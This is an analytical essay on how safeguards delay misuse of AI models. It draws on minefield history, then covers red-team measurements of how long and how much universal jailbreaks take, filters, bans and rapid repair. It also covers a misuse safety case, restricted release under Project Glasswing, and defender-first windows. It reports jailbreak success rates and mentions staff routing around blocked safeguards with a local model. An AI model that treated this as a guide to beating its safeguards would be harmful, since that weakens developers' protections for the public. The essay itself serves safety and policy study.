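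The remaining disagreement is about how far anti-personnel mines protect anti-tank mines. If soldiers can walk safely through an anti-tank minefield, they can lift the mines by hand. Roy and Friesen report that the British laid few anti-personnel mines at Gazala in Libya in 1942, and that German tank crews got out and cleared their own lanes. Mahoney thinks Rommel had the same problem at El Alamein. British infantry crossed the belts fairly easily and then shielded the engineers clearing lanes for the tanks.

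Roy and Friesen write that machine guns were enough to keep soldiers from lifting mines. The British at Gazala had neither anti-personnel mines nor direct fire covering their minefields. The example therefore shows that anti-tank mines need some protection, but not that it has to come from other mines. A defender with enough troops to keep watch can probably use guns instead of anti-personnel mines. A defender who is short of troops has more reason to want the mines, but without covering fire they will delay a well-equipped attacker less.

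Anti-personnel mines have sometimes stopped infantry. In Korea in March 1952, an American platoon under Lieutenant Bernard Trainor captured a hill and hastily laid mines in front of its new position. The Chinese counterattacked two nights later. Trainor believed the mines had saved his platoon, though it was also firing machine guns at the attackers. Roy and Friesen quote a German report from 1943 in which Soviet troops suffered heavy losses in a minefield and didn't attack again even after they knew where the mines were. The report attributed the "substantial respite" that followed entirely to the mines. Both accounts come from the defending side, and neither includes an estimate of how long an attack without mines would have taken to succeed.

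### Why mined positions are hard to compare

Commanders usually put mines where they also put their best troops, most of their guns and their other obstacles, all of which make an attack take longer. Because of this selection problem, comparing attacks on mined and unmined positions does not isolate the delay caused by the mines.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose half of a hundred positions are strongly defended. Without mines, a strong position holds out for 10 hours and a weak one for 2. Mines add exactly 2 hours to either, but most of the mined positions are strong.

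| | Mined | Not mined |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly defended | 40 positions, 12 hours each | 10 positions, 10 hours each |
| Weakly defended | 10 positions, 4 hours each | 40 positions, 2 hours each |
| Average delay | 10.4 hours | 3.6 hours |

The mined positions hold out 6.8 hours longer on average, but the mines account for only 2 of those hours. To measure the mines' effect, a historian has to compare mined and unmined positions of similar strength. This is hard with real battles, because few are similar in everything except the mines.

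The evidence can also understate how useful mines are. If an attacker avoids mined ground, as the British may have done near Stanley, breach records omit his detour. Retreating armies also leave mines on undefended roads, so a sample with many such roads could make mines look less useful than they are in a defended position.

Alam Halfa is less affected by selection than most cases, since Rommel chose the sector believing it had few mines and light defences. How far he fell behind his timetable is therefore a reasonable measure of the effect of what he hadn't expected, but that includes shellfire as well as mines. The October attack on the same belts doesn't separate their effects either, because by then different defenders held the belts and mines had been added.

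The effects of mines and guns may not be separable. Suppose guns alone delay an attacker for 4 hours, mines alone for 1 hour, and both together for 10, because the mines hold him under fire and the fire stops him from clearing them. Removing the mines from a position with guns would then shorten the delay by 6 hours, while adding mines to an undefended road would lengthen it by only 1. An officer who values mines highly for a defended line and a critic who sees little value in abandoned minefields could therefore both be right.

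## Safeguards against the misuse of AI models

Minefields delayed attackers most where defenders were watching and could shoot. AI safeguards also work better when the developer is watching, because a refusal alone may delay a misuser by only a few minutes. No developer can expect safeguards to stop everyone. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, that some prompt will get around any finite set of guardrails. The proof doesn't show how to find that prompt or how long the search takes. Vassilev therefore aims to make the search require more resources than attackers have, which means using safeguards to delay attacks.

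### How safeguards take up a misuser's time

Refusal training forces a misuser to keep trying different approaches. If one attempt in *n* works and each takes *m* minutes, finding one that works takes *n* × *m* minutes on average.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several kinds of filter. Some monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through. Others scan certain conversations in real time, and automated systems look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. If one attempt in 20 gets past the refusal training and one in 10 of those also gets past the filters, a person who makes one attempt a minute needs 20 minutes on average without filters and 200 minutes with them. The filters add three hours in this example, but a method that gets past both the refusal training and the filters at once would remove that delay.

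Account bans make misusers lose more time when an attempt fails, because they have to open a new account before trying again. This takes longer if the developer checks identities. Fear of a ban, or of a report to the police, may also make people try less often.

With rapid repair, the developer learns of a working jailbreak and changes the model or the filters to block it. Anyone who relied on that jailbreak has to search for another. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, says its work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, and led to fixes.

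### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute has a red team, a group of staff who pose as attackers. According to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the team found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

But some systems took much longer to break than others. The red team tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second, about forty times as long. Between the two releases, several companies added filters and put more work into finding and repairing universal jailbreaks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the red team's leader, gives further comparisons.

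| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different topics | About 10 minutes for other harmful topics | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

A summary published with the talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

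The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of these differences to how much effort companies put into their defences and where they deploy them. Some filters cover only one topic, and topics with few legitimate uses are easier to block without annoying honest users. More capable models are not much harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attacks.

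Newer results still show a wide gap between developers. A 2026 New York Times article, republished by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, says the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. At least one company had therefore extended strong safeguards beyond biology.

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues measured the barrier in dollars instead of hours. They work with FAR.AI, an AI security research nonprofit. In July 2026 they tested each of four leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking. The lower limits in the last column come from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI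 Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The costs apply to someone who already has the nonprofit's toolkit. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, so the two results of zero don't prove that these models are secure. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a particular target. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card, reports that the UK Institute found universal jailbreaks that got GPT-5.6 to help with hacking in every round of testing up to its launch. Some took only hours,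 though the testers had far more access than an ordinary user.

A newer version of a model isn't always better protected. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas they produced about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

### What expert hours do and don't measure

The time needed for an attack rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours partly because the expert in the first test used a publicly known attack, while the red team in the second had to develop a new one. Seven hours is a good estimate of the delay for the first expert to develop an attack, but not for anyone who can copy it.

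Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. An hour of the team's work therefore probably achieves more in 2026 than it did in 2024, and a barrier that still takes 7 hours to break may have become stronger. Automation makes the comparison harder still, because expert hours don't include the searching a computer does. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

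Novices would take far longer than experts to develop a similar attack, according to the UK AI Security Institute. But there are many more novices. Suppose a novice has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a jailbreak in an hour. If a thousand novices each try for an hour, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

Expert hours also don't measure harm. The Institute warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the test doesn't measure whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Someone with a correct laboratory procedure still needs materials, equipment and skill. But a 7-hour delay is short compared with the weeks or months such a project may take.

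### When one person shares a method

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and the time each is willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 hours. The share who would still be trying after *t* hours is then

e<sup>−*t*/2</sup>.

Of 1,000 people trying to misuse a model, about 920 would persist long enough to get past a barrier that takes 10 minutes to break, but only about 30 would get past one that takes 7 hours. If those times are for experts and novices take ten times as long, novices would need 100 minutes for the first barrier and 70 hours for the second. About 43 per cent of novices would then get past the first, and almost none would get past the second.

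These figures hold only if everyone searches alone. If each of the 30 who get through has a one-in-ten chance of publishing the method, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of them does. Hobbyists with no harmful aim may also publish one. Everyone else then needs only the time it takes to find the post and copy the method.

In a draft system for rating jailbreaks, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, scores how easy a jailbreak is to discover separately from how easy it is to deploy, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

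Repairing a safeguard limits how long a shared method of bypassing it is useful. Suppose the 1,000 people arrive over 100 days, ten a day, and on day 51 somebody publishes a method that takes 10 minutes to copy.

| What happens to the published method | People who get through in 100 days |
|---|---|
| Nobody publishes one | 30 |
| The developer repairs the flaw after 1 day | 39 |
| The developer repairs the flaw after 30 days | 297 |
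| The developer never repairs the flaw | 475 |

A developer who repairs the flaw within a day keeps most of the benefit of the 7-hour barrier, but they first have to learn that the jailbreak exists. Jailbreaks posted on a public forum are easy to notice, while those that a few people sell privately may last for months. Filters that record suspicious conversations help developers find private ones, as does paying people who report them.

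Bans matter most while people are still searching for a way past the filters, because their failed attempts reveal the misuse. Someone who copies a working method may never trigger a filter. If bans make the search longer, fewer people find a method they could share.

Open-weight models lose both protections, because the developer can't control people's copies. The initial barrier is also low. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals and that users can switch off separate filters. Developers can instead leave harmful material out of the training data. Early evidence suggests this can keep a model from learning some dangerous skills, but it isn't clear how well it works in practice.

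Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. The Institute cites external estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap also applies to a dangerous skill, even perfect safeguards on closed models would delay its misuse by only about that long, unless the developers of open models also withheld the skill.

### Turning evasion time into an estimate of risk

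A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

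The developer begins with a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of a dangerous project. Red-team members, who earn bonuses for succeeding, try to get useful answers to them. The developer records how many of the requests each member has gotten answered after a given time.

During this test, red-team members keep their accounts, because constant bans would leave them less time to search. They learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds time to their scores. The developer decides how much to add by having a separate team try to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts allow for illegal methods that the team can't use.

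The imaginary developer repairs known jailbreaks every 24 hours. In the test, it also repairs them after every three fulfilled requests, because experts judge that a novice couldn't use more than three answers a day. Without this rule, a red-team member who found a universal jailbreak could fulfil every request before the next repair.

The developer then has to convert time into risk. Let *Q* be the number of requests a novice makes per day when the assistant has no safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the extra time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards. A novice who would have made *r* requests in *r*/*Q* days now needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to get equally far. If *p* is the chance of success after a given time,

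*p*<sub>with safeguards</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>without safeguards</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

Experts also estimate how long people would be willing to work on the project, how many try each year, and how much damage a success would do. The yearly risk is the number of attempts multiplied by the average chance of success and the damage per success. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant to get the risk that the assistant adds.

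An invented example shows why repair matters in this calculation. Suppose 20 people a year each start a project that needs 60 answers from the assistant, and they get two per working day. The time they are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 working days, and a tenth of those who finish succeed. Finding a universal jailbreak takes one working day, roughly the 7 hours in the Institute's test. Without the assistant, the project takes 120 days.

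| Situation | Working days needed | Share who persist | Successes per year | Successes added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 2% | 0.04 | None |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 37% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Safeguards, but no repairs | 31 | 36% | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Safeguards, with each jailbreak repaired after one day's use | 60 | 14% | 0.27 | 0.23 |

A barrier that takes a working day to pass, and has to be passed only once, has almost no effect on someone prepared to work for a month. If the person has to search for a new jailbreak after each day's use, the project takes twice as long and the added risk falls by about two thirds. This assumes that the developer notices every jailbreak within a day of its use. The safety case likewise assumes 24-hour repairs by a hypothetical company.

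Clymer and colleagues also consider what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. In their simulation, people already working on a project keep their progress and continue at a faster rate. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to rise above the developer's limit. The developer has promised to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access within one month, so the response comes in time.

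That margin exists because the simulated projects are slow. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to harm that someone could cause in a few days or with a few requests. If a misuser needs only an afternoon's help with a hacking tool, even a repair made within 24 hours comes too late. The method also works poorly when there are many routes to harm, because no short list of requests can represent them all.

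The estimate depends heavily on expert judgement about how many people would try, how patient they are and how likely they are to succeed. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A developer can choose pessimistic values, but overly pessimistic ones will produce repeated false alarms. The model is probably more useful for comparing safeguards, as in the table, than for deciding whether the absolute risk is acceptable.

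### Attackers who work at scale

Weak defences can still be enough against people who attack large numbers of targets for money. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, researchers at Microsoft, asked in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) why most internet users come to no harm although many are careless about security. They answered that a criminal who attacks millions of people has to make a profit on average, after paying for the failed attempts. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally give a criminal access to their bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the information is worth.

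This argument depends on costs that recur with every target. Suppose a fraudster wants an AI model to write messages to 10,000 people and expects to earn an average of 5 cents from each, or $500. A universal jailbreak that costs $278 to find leaves him a profit of $222, and the more people he writes to, the less the jailbreak costs per person. But if the developer closes his account after every 100 messages and a new one costs $20, he needs 100 accounts, which cost $2,000, to earn the same $500. Bans discourage him even though each one is a small obstacle. Either cost would do little to deter someone who expects to make $10,000 from a single victim.

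Timm and colleagues point out that someone stopped by one model's safeguards can look for another model that will help. If all four models in their test can do what the misuser wants, getting past the safeguards costs $58, however strong the other three models' safeguards are. Better safeguards on the most capable models delay only those who need something that less capable models can't do. The Frontier Model Forum's ratings account for this by giving a jailbreak zero for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond existing models and tools, according to Tom's Hardware.

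### What safeguards cost the developer and ordinary users

Filters need computing power for every conversation they check, including harmless ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers reported that one set of filters added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

The filters refuse an extra 3,800 of every million requests. If ten of those million requests come from people planning serious harm and the filters stop nine of them, they refuse more than 400 harmless requests for each dangerous one. This may be acceptable if the harm is grave enough, but banning people over one flagged request is risky, since nearly all of them would be innocent.

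A developer can wait for several flags before banning anyone. If errors were spread evenly, fewer than one in a hundred honest users would be wrongly flagged three times in 100 requests. But errors probably concentrate on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. A virologist with a tenth of their requests wrongly flagged would almost certainly reach three flags in 100 requests.

OpenAI reports that the hacking safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledges that they can get in the way of harmless users, and lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The tenfold figure doesn't measure how much misuse the safeguards prevent, because "potentially harmful" activity can include a security engineer testing their own company's software.

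Searching for weaknesses before a release also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI's automated searches for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, an older Nvidia graphics processor. At an assumed price of one to two dollars an hour, this would have cost about $0.7–1.4 million. OpenAI plans to keep running automated tests for as long as the model is in use.

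## Restricted release and the use of the time it buys

Safeguards delay people who already have access to a model. A developer can also delay a model's public release and give it first to people who can strengthen the likely targets of attack. This creates a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a capability before the public does. The window prevents harm only if these defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a similar capability.

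### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. They were to use it to find and fix vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit) in widely used software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse, according to Anthropic's 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

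Within weeks the partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which it rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic didn't say how many vulnerabilities the partners had fixed in total, so it's unclear whether Mozilla's record is typical.

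More figures are available for open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and has published running totals. Alan Coopersmith (2026) copied the first count of reports and patches to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Patrick Garrity, 2026), a critical review for the security company VulnCheck, gives figures for September. The latest count is from Anthropic (2026).

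| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| September | 26,153 | About 2,300 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched rose from 6 to 12 per cent between May and November. But Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws in that time and learned of only 532 more patches, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

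Garrity doubts these totals. In September he found only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, although Anthropic's headline count was 421. By November the ledger listed 217 fixed flaws, as well as 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic publishes a flaw's details only after the deadline for fixing it, which may explain part of the difference. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also found the data suspicious and complained that outsiders couldn't check it. By either count, most of the reported flaws had no known patch.

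Many of the flaws are probably less dangerous than Claude first rated them. Among the findings for which Garrity could compare Claude's ratings with the maintainers', Claude had rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

### Why fixing was slower than finding

The model can search for flaws around the clock, but people do most of the later work. A reviewer reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The maintainer then confirms the problem and designs, tests and releases a patch. By November six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, or 17 per cent, and judged 94 per cent of the ones they reviewed to be real. Anthropic says this human review limits how fast it can report flaws.

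Maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor reports written with AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Others asked it to send its findings without waiting for a review. By November Anthropic had sent 3,225 reports, nearly two thirds of the total, without an independent check. This speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. He analysed 34 of them and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

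In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a high or critical flaw at two weeks. That average presumably covers only the 75 flaws that maintainers had already patched, out of the 530 Anthropic had reported, so it would leave out the slow cases.

The share of flaws with a known patch in November was low partly because many of the reports were recent. Finders conventionally give maintainers 90 days before publishing the details of a flaw, and more than half of the reports in the ledger were added after Garrity's September review. The older reports are a better test, but even if all 629 patches had been for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, only 39 per cent of those flaws would have had a known patch more than five months later.

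Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Microsoft released more than 5,100 security fixes in the first eleven months of 2026, or about 460 a month, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Hackaday credits AI tools in general, so these figures don't show how much Glasswing contributed.

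A patch protects users only once they install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer has released a fix, even if no one has installed it. In November the research firm Calif disclosed Java4Shell, a flaw in software that runs Java programs. Users have to replace that software everywhere they have a copy, according to a later edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). A patch can also increase the danger for people who are slow to install it, because attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. Google found at least one operation that turns new patches into working attacks without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

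Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished checking them. Customers who do this get patches sooner but take on more of the risk that a patch is faulty.

Secrecy can also end early. Calif had planned to keep Java4Shell quiet until a fix was ready, but the details leaked. It went public on 17 November, and the developers released their fixes the same afternoon. A leak had also cut short the preparation for another Calif finding the month before. Other people may also discover a flaw independently. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen this several times with flaws that AI tools had found, and now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Garrity found 18 Glasswing flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. An attacker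 who finds one of these flaws doesn't need a model as good as Mythos Preview, so the defenders' lead on that flaw may be much shorter than their lead in AI.

Most unpatched flaws may never cause harm. Of roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities that received public identification numbers in 2026, only about 200 had been added by mid-November to the U.S. government's list of those known to be under attack. The list omits attacks that nobody has noticed, but it suggests that a few hundred well-chosen patches may reduce harm more than thousands of others.

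### How soon others catch up

The defenders lose their advantage when attackers can use a similar model. That may happen because a rival company develops one, somebody steals one, or an open-weight model becomes good enough. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

One rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, took much less time to catch up. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) observed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, in both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Schneier denies that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, restricting access to it delayed attackers very little. But a closed model from another company still has that company's safeguards, which someone misusing the model may need hours to get past, while an open-weight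 model can run without any.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it matched a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the longer attacks less weight because it had few of them. It also made little effort to get the best out of the open models, so the real lag may be slightly shorter.

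GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before the jump in April, but AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview. The next evidence came from Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published on 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, compared Kimi K3 with the leading American models.

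| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a simulated attack of 32 steps | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the two best |
| Full control of the target in 41 tasks that require writing an attack | 0 | 20 on average |

The lag therefore depends on what an attacker needs. Less than four months after the launch of Glasswing, anyone with enough computing power could download and run a model that sometimes completed an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network. The same model was still far behind at writing attacks for difficult targets. The simulated network also had no defenders trying to stop the intruder, so the model's success rate of one in ten might be lower against a real company.

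### The chance that defenders finish first

Daniel Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculates how likely a defender-first window is to work. In his analysis, the selected defenders must have protection in place before the public release and before a capable adversary gets an adequate substitute for the withheld model. The substitute can come from any source, including theft.

He assumes that the defenders finish at a constant rate *μ* per year and the adversary gets a substitute at a constant rate *λ*. Their average times are then 1/*μ* and 1/*λ* years. The chance that the defenders finish in a short interval d*t* around time *t* is *μ*e<sup>−*μt*</sup>d*t*, and the chance that the adversary still has no substitute is e<sup>−*λt*</sup>. If the public release comes after *τ* years, adding up these chances over the window gives

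∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*τ*</sup> *μ*e<sup>−*μt*</sup> e<sup>−*λt*</sup> d*t* = *μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e<sup>−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*</sup>).

The fraction in front is the chance that the defenders finish before the adversary if there is no public release. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release.

Commey's baseline for *λ* is 0.95, which means the adversary needs just over a year on average. The table uses that value with three deployment speeds.

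| Defenders' average time | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months (*μ* = 0.5) | 10% | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| 6 months (*μ* = 2) | 35% | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 4.8 months (*μ* = 2.5, Commey's baseline) | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% |

Defenders who need two years on average have a 34 per cent chance even if the developer never releases the model. If they cut their average time to six months, a six-month window would give them a 52 per cent chance. Funding reviewers and maintainers may therefore do more good than lengthening the window.

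*μ* may be low for Glasswing's open-source work. If no more than 39 per cent of the flaws reported by 22 May had a patch 164 days later, *μ* is at most about 1.1, and a six-month window would succeed about 34 per cent of the time. But 1,129 of the 1,596 reports were sent unchecked. If half of the unchecked ones needed no patch, the upper limit on *μ* rises to about 2.1 and the chance of success to 54 per cent. Both estimates assume, in the defenders' favour, that every patch was for a flaw reported by 22 May and that users installed it at once.

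The adversary's rate is no better known. An average of six months, within AISI's range for open-weight models, would make *λ* equal to 2. Defenders who also need six months on average would then have a 43 per cent chance of finishing before the adversary and within a six-month window. Commey warns against equating the lag between release dates with the time an adversary needs. A spy agency might steal the model in its first week, while a small criminal group might be unable to run the open-weight version. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3.

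A constant rate also means that an adversary who doesn't yet have a substitute is as likely to get one in the first week as in any later week. This is realistic for theft but less so for training a new model, which takes time. If the substitute always arrived after exactly six months, the same defenders would succeed 63 per cent of the time instead of 43 per cent.

Some organisations will be ready when others aren't, but the formula treats the defence as a single job with one finishing time. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, while about 200 organisations had access through Glasswing after the June expansion. Fixing widely used software protects many people who have no access to the tools, but it doesn't repair programs that a hospital or water company has written for its own use.

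### When withholding delays defenders more

Defenders outside the selected group also have to wait. Commey argues that a restriction can delay them more than it delays the adversaries the developer worries about most. A state or a well-funded criminal group may steal a model or buy access through an intermediary, while a volunteer maintainer or a small hospital probably can't.

In his baseline, these other defenders get a substitute at a rate of 0.70 a year, compared with 0.95 for the adversary. After a year of restriction, the adversary has a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and the defenders have a 50 per cent chance. A public release would have given both of them the model, raising the adversary's chance of having it or a substitute by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. If the model is equally useful to both, the defenders gain more from the release.

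This doesn't prove that the developer should release the model. Casual misusers have almost no other way to get the capability, so they gain nearly all of it from a public release. Defenders may also have better alternatives than the adversary does. If their rate is 1.5 and the adversary's is 0.2, a release adds 82 points for the adversary after a year but only 22 for the defenders.

A July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, showed how a restriction can hinder defenders. Staff tried to analyse records of the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the attack commands in the records. They finished the work with a copy of GLM-5.2 on their own computers. The restriction in this case was a safeguard rather than a delayed release, and Hugging Face did not publish how many hours it cost the staff. The company recommended keeping safeguards on commercial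 models but having an approved model ready to run in-house.

Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing open weights with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, a defender-first window followed by such a release in 31 per cent, permanent control in 18 per cent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. He chose the ranges for the assumptions for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities. Permanent control's share fell to 8 per cent with narrower ranges and rose to 32 per cent with wider ones. The model is more useful for identifying what a developer should measure, such as how long defenders take to deploy a patch, than for choosing a policy.

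He recommends tying a defender-first release to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems. The milestones would help show whether defenders are using their early access, but they wouldn't stop adversaries from catching up before defenders reach them. The developer may also profit from keeping access exclusive, so outsiders have reason to check whether a longer window is helping defenders.

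### Using the time for adaptation

Besides patching software, societies can use the time to reduce the harm that an AI capability will do once it has spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that they should, because restrictions on AI become harder to maintain as the cost of building a given capability falls. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered similar performance for a tenth of that.

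Measures against harmful use can be grouped into three kinds by when they act. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, for example by keeping staff contact details away from people who send fraudulent emails. Defence stops an attempt from succeeding, for example by training staff to recognise those emails. Remedy limits the damage after an attempt succeeds. Remedies for an attack on a power grid include spare equipment and plans for rapid repair, which can help even when the defenders have not found the flaw that the attacker used.

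The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available to prepare an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when that capability becomes widely available. A society can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a model, or by forecasting the danger sooner, which doesn't keep anyone from using the model. For hacking, Toner suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure change their security practices, building new defensive tools into common software, and planning for recovery from major attacks. For biological threats, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as illustrations because she isn't an expert in either field.

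The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan agree with much of this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They think restrictions can gain a few months at most. Governments that try to extend that time may end up licensing models and controlling what researchers publish. A restriction also depends on a single barrier, which could fail suddenly if someone finds a much cheaper way to train a capable model, leaving a society that had relied on it unprepared.

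The main practical objection is that adaptation may take longer than the buffer. An AI company can restrict a model on its own, but better security in schools, hospitals and small public agencies requires money and work from thousands of organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the U.S. government has a poor record of coordinating such work. They would still rather improve that record than rely on restrictions, but improving it doesn't help defenders who have only a few months.

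Toner accepts that the strategy could fail. Preparation may prove too difficult, or several new threats may arrive at once. Someone could also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no time to prepare because attackers would already have the models. She limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

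## Attackers that use AI to do the tedious work

Many defences of ordinary computer systems work by making an attack laborious, which discourages attackers who get tired or have to pay others for their time. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, a report for Anthropic, that defences whose value comes mainly from this friction may become much weaker when a capable model does the labour. They expect hard barriers to remain important.

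### Laborious defences and hard barriers

A hard barrier blocks a line of attack outright. For example, if a hospital keeps old patient records on a disk that isn't connected to any network, nobody can reach them over the network, however long they try.

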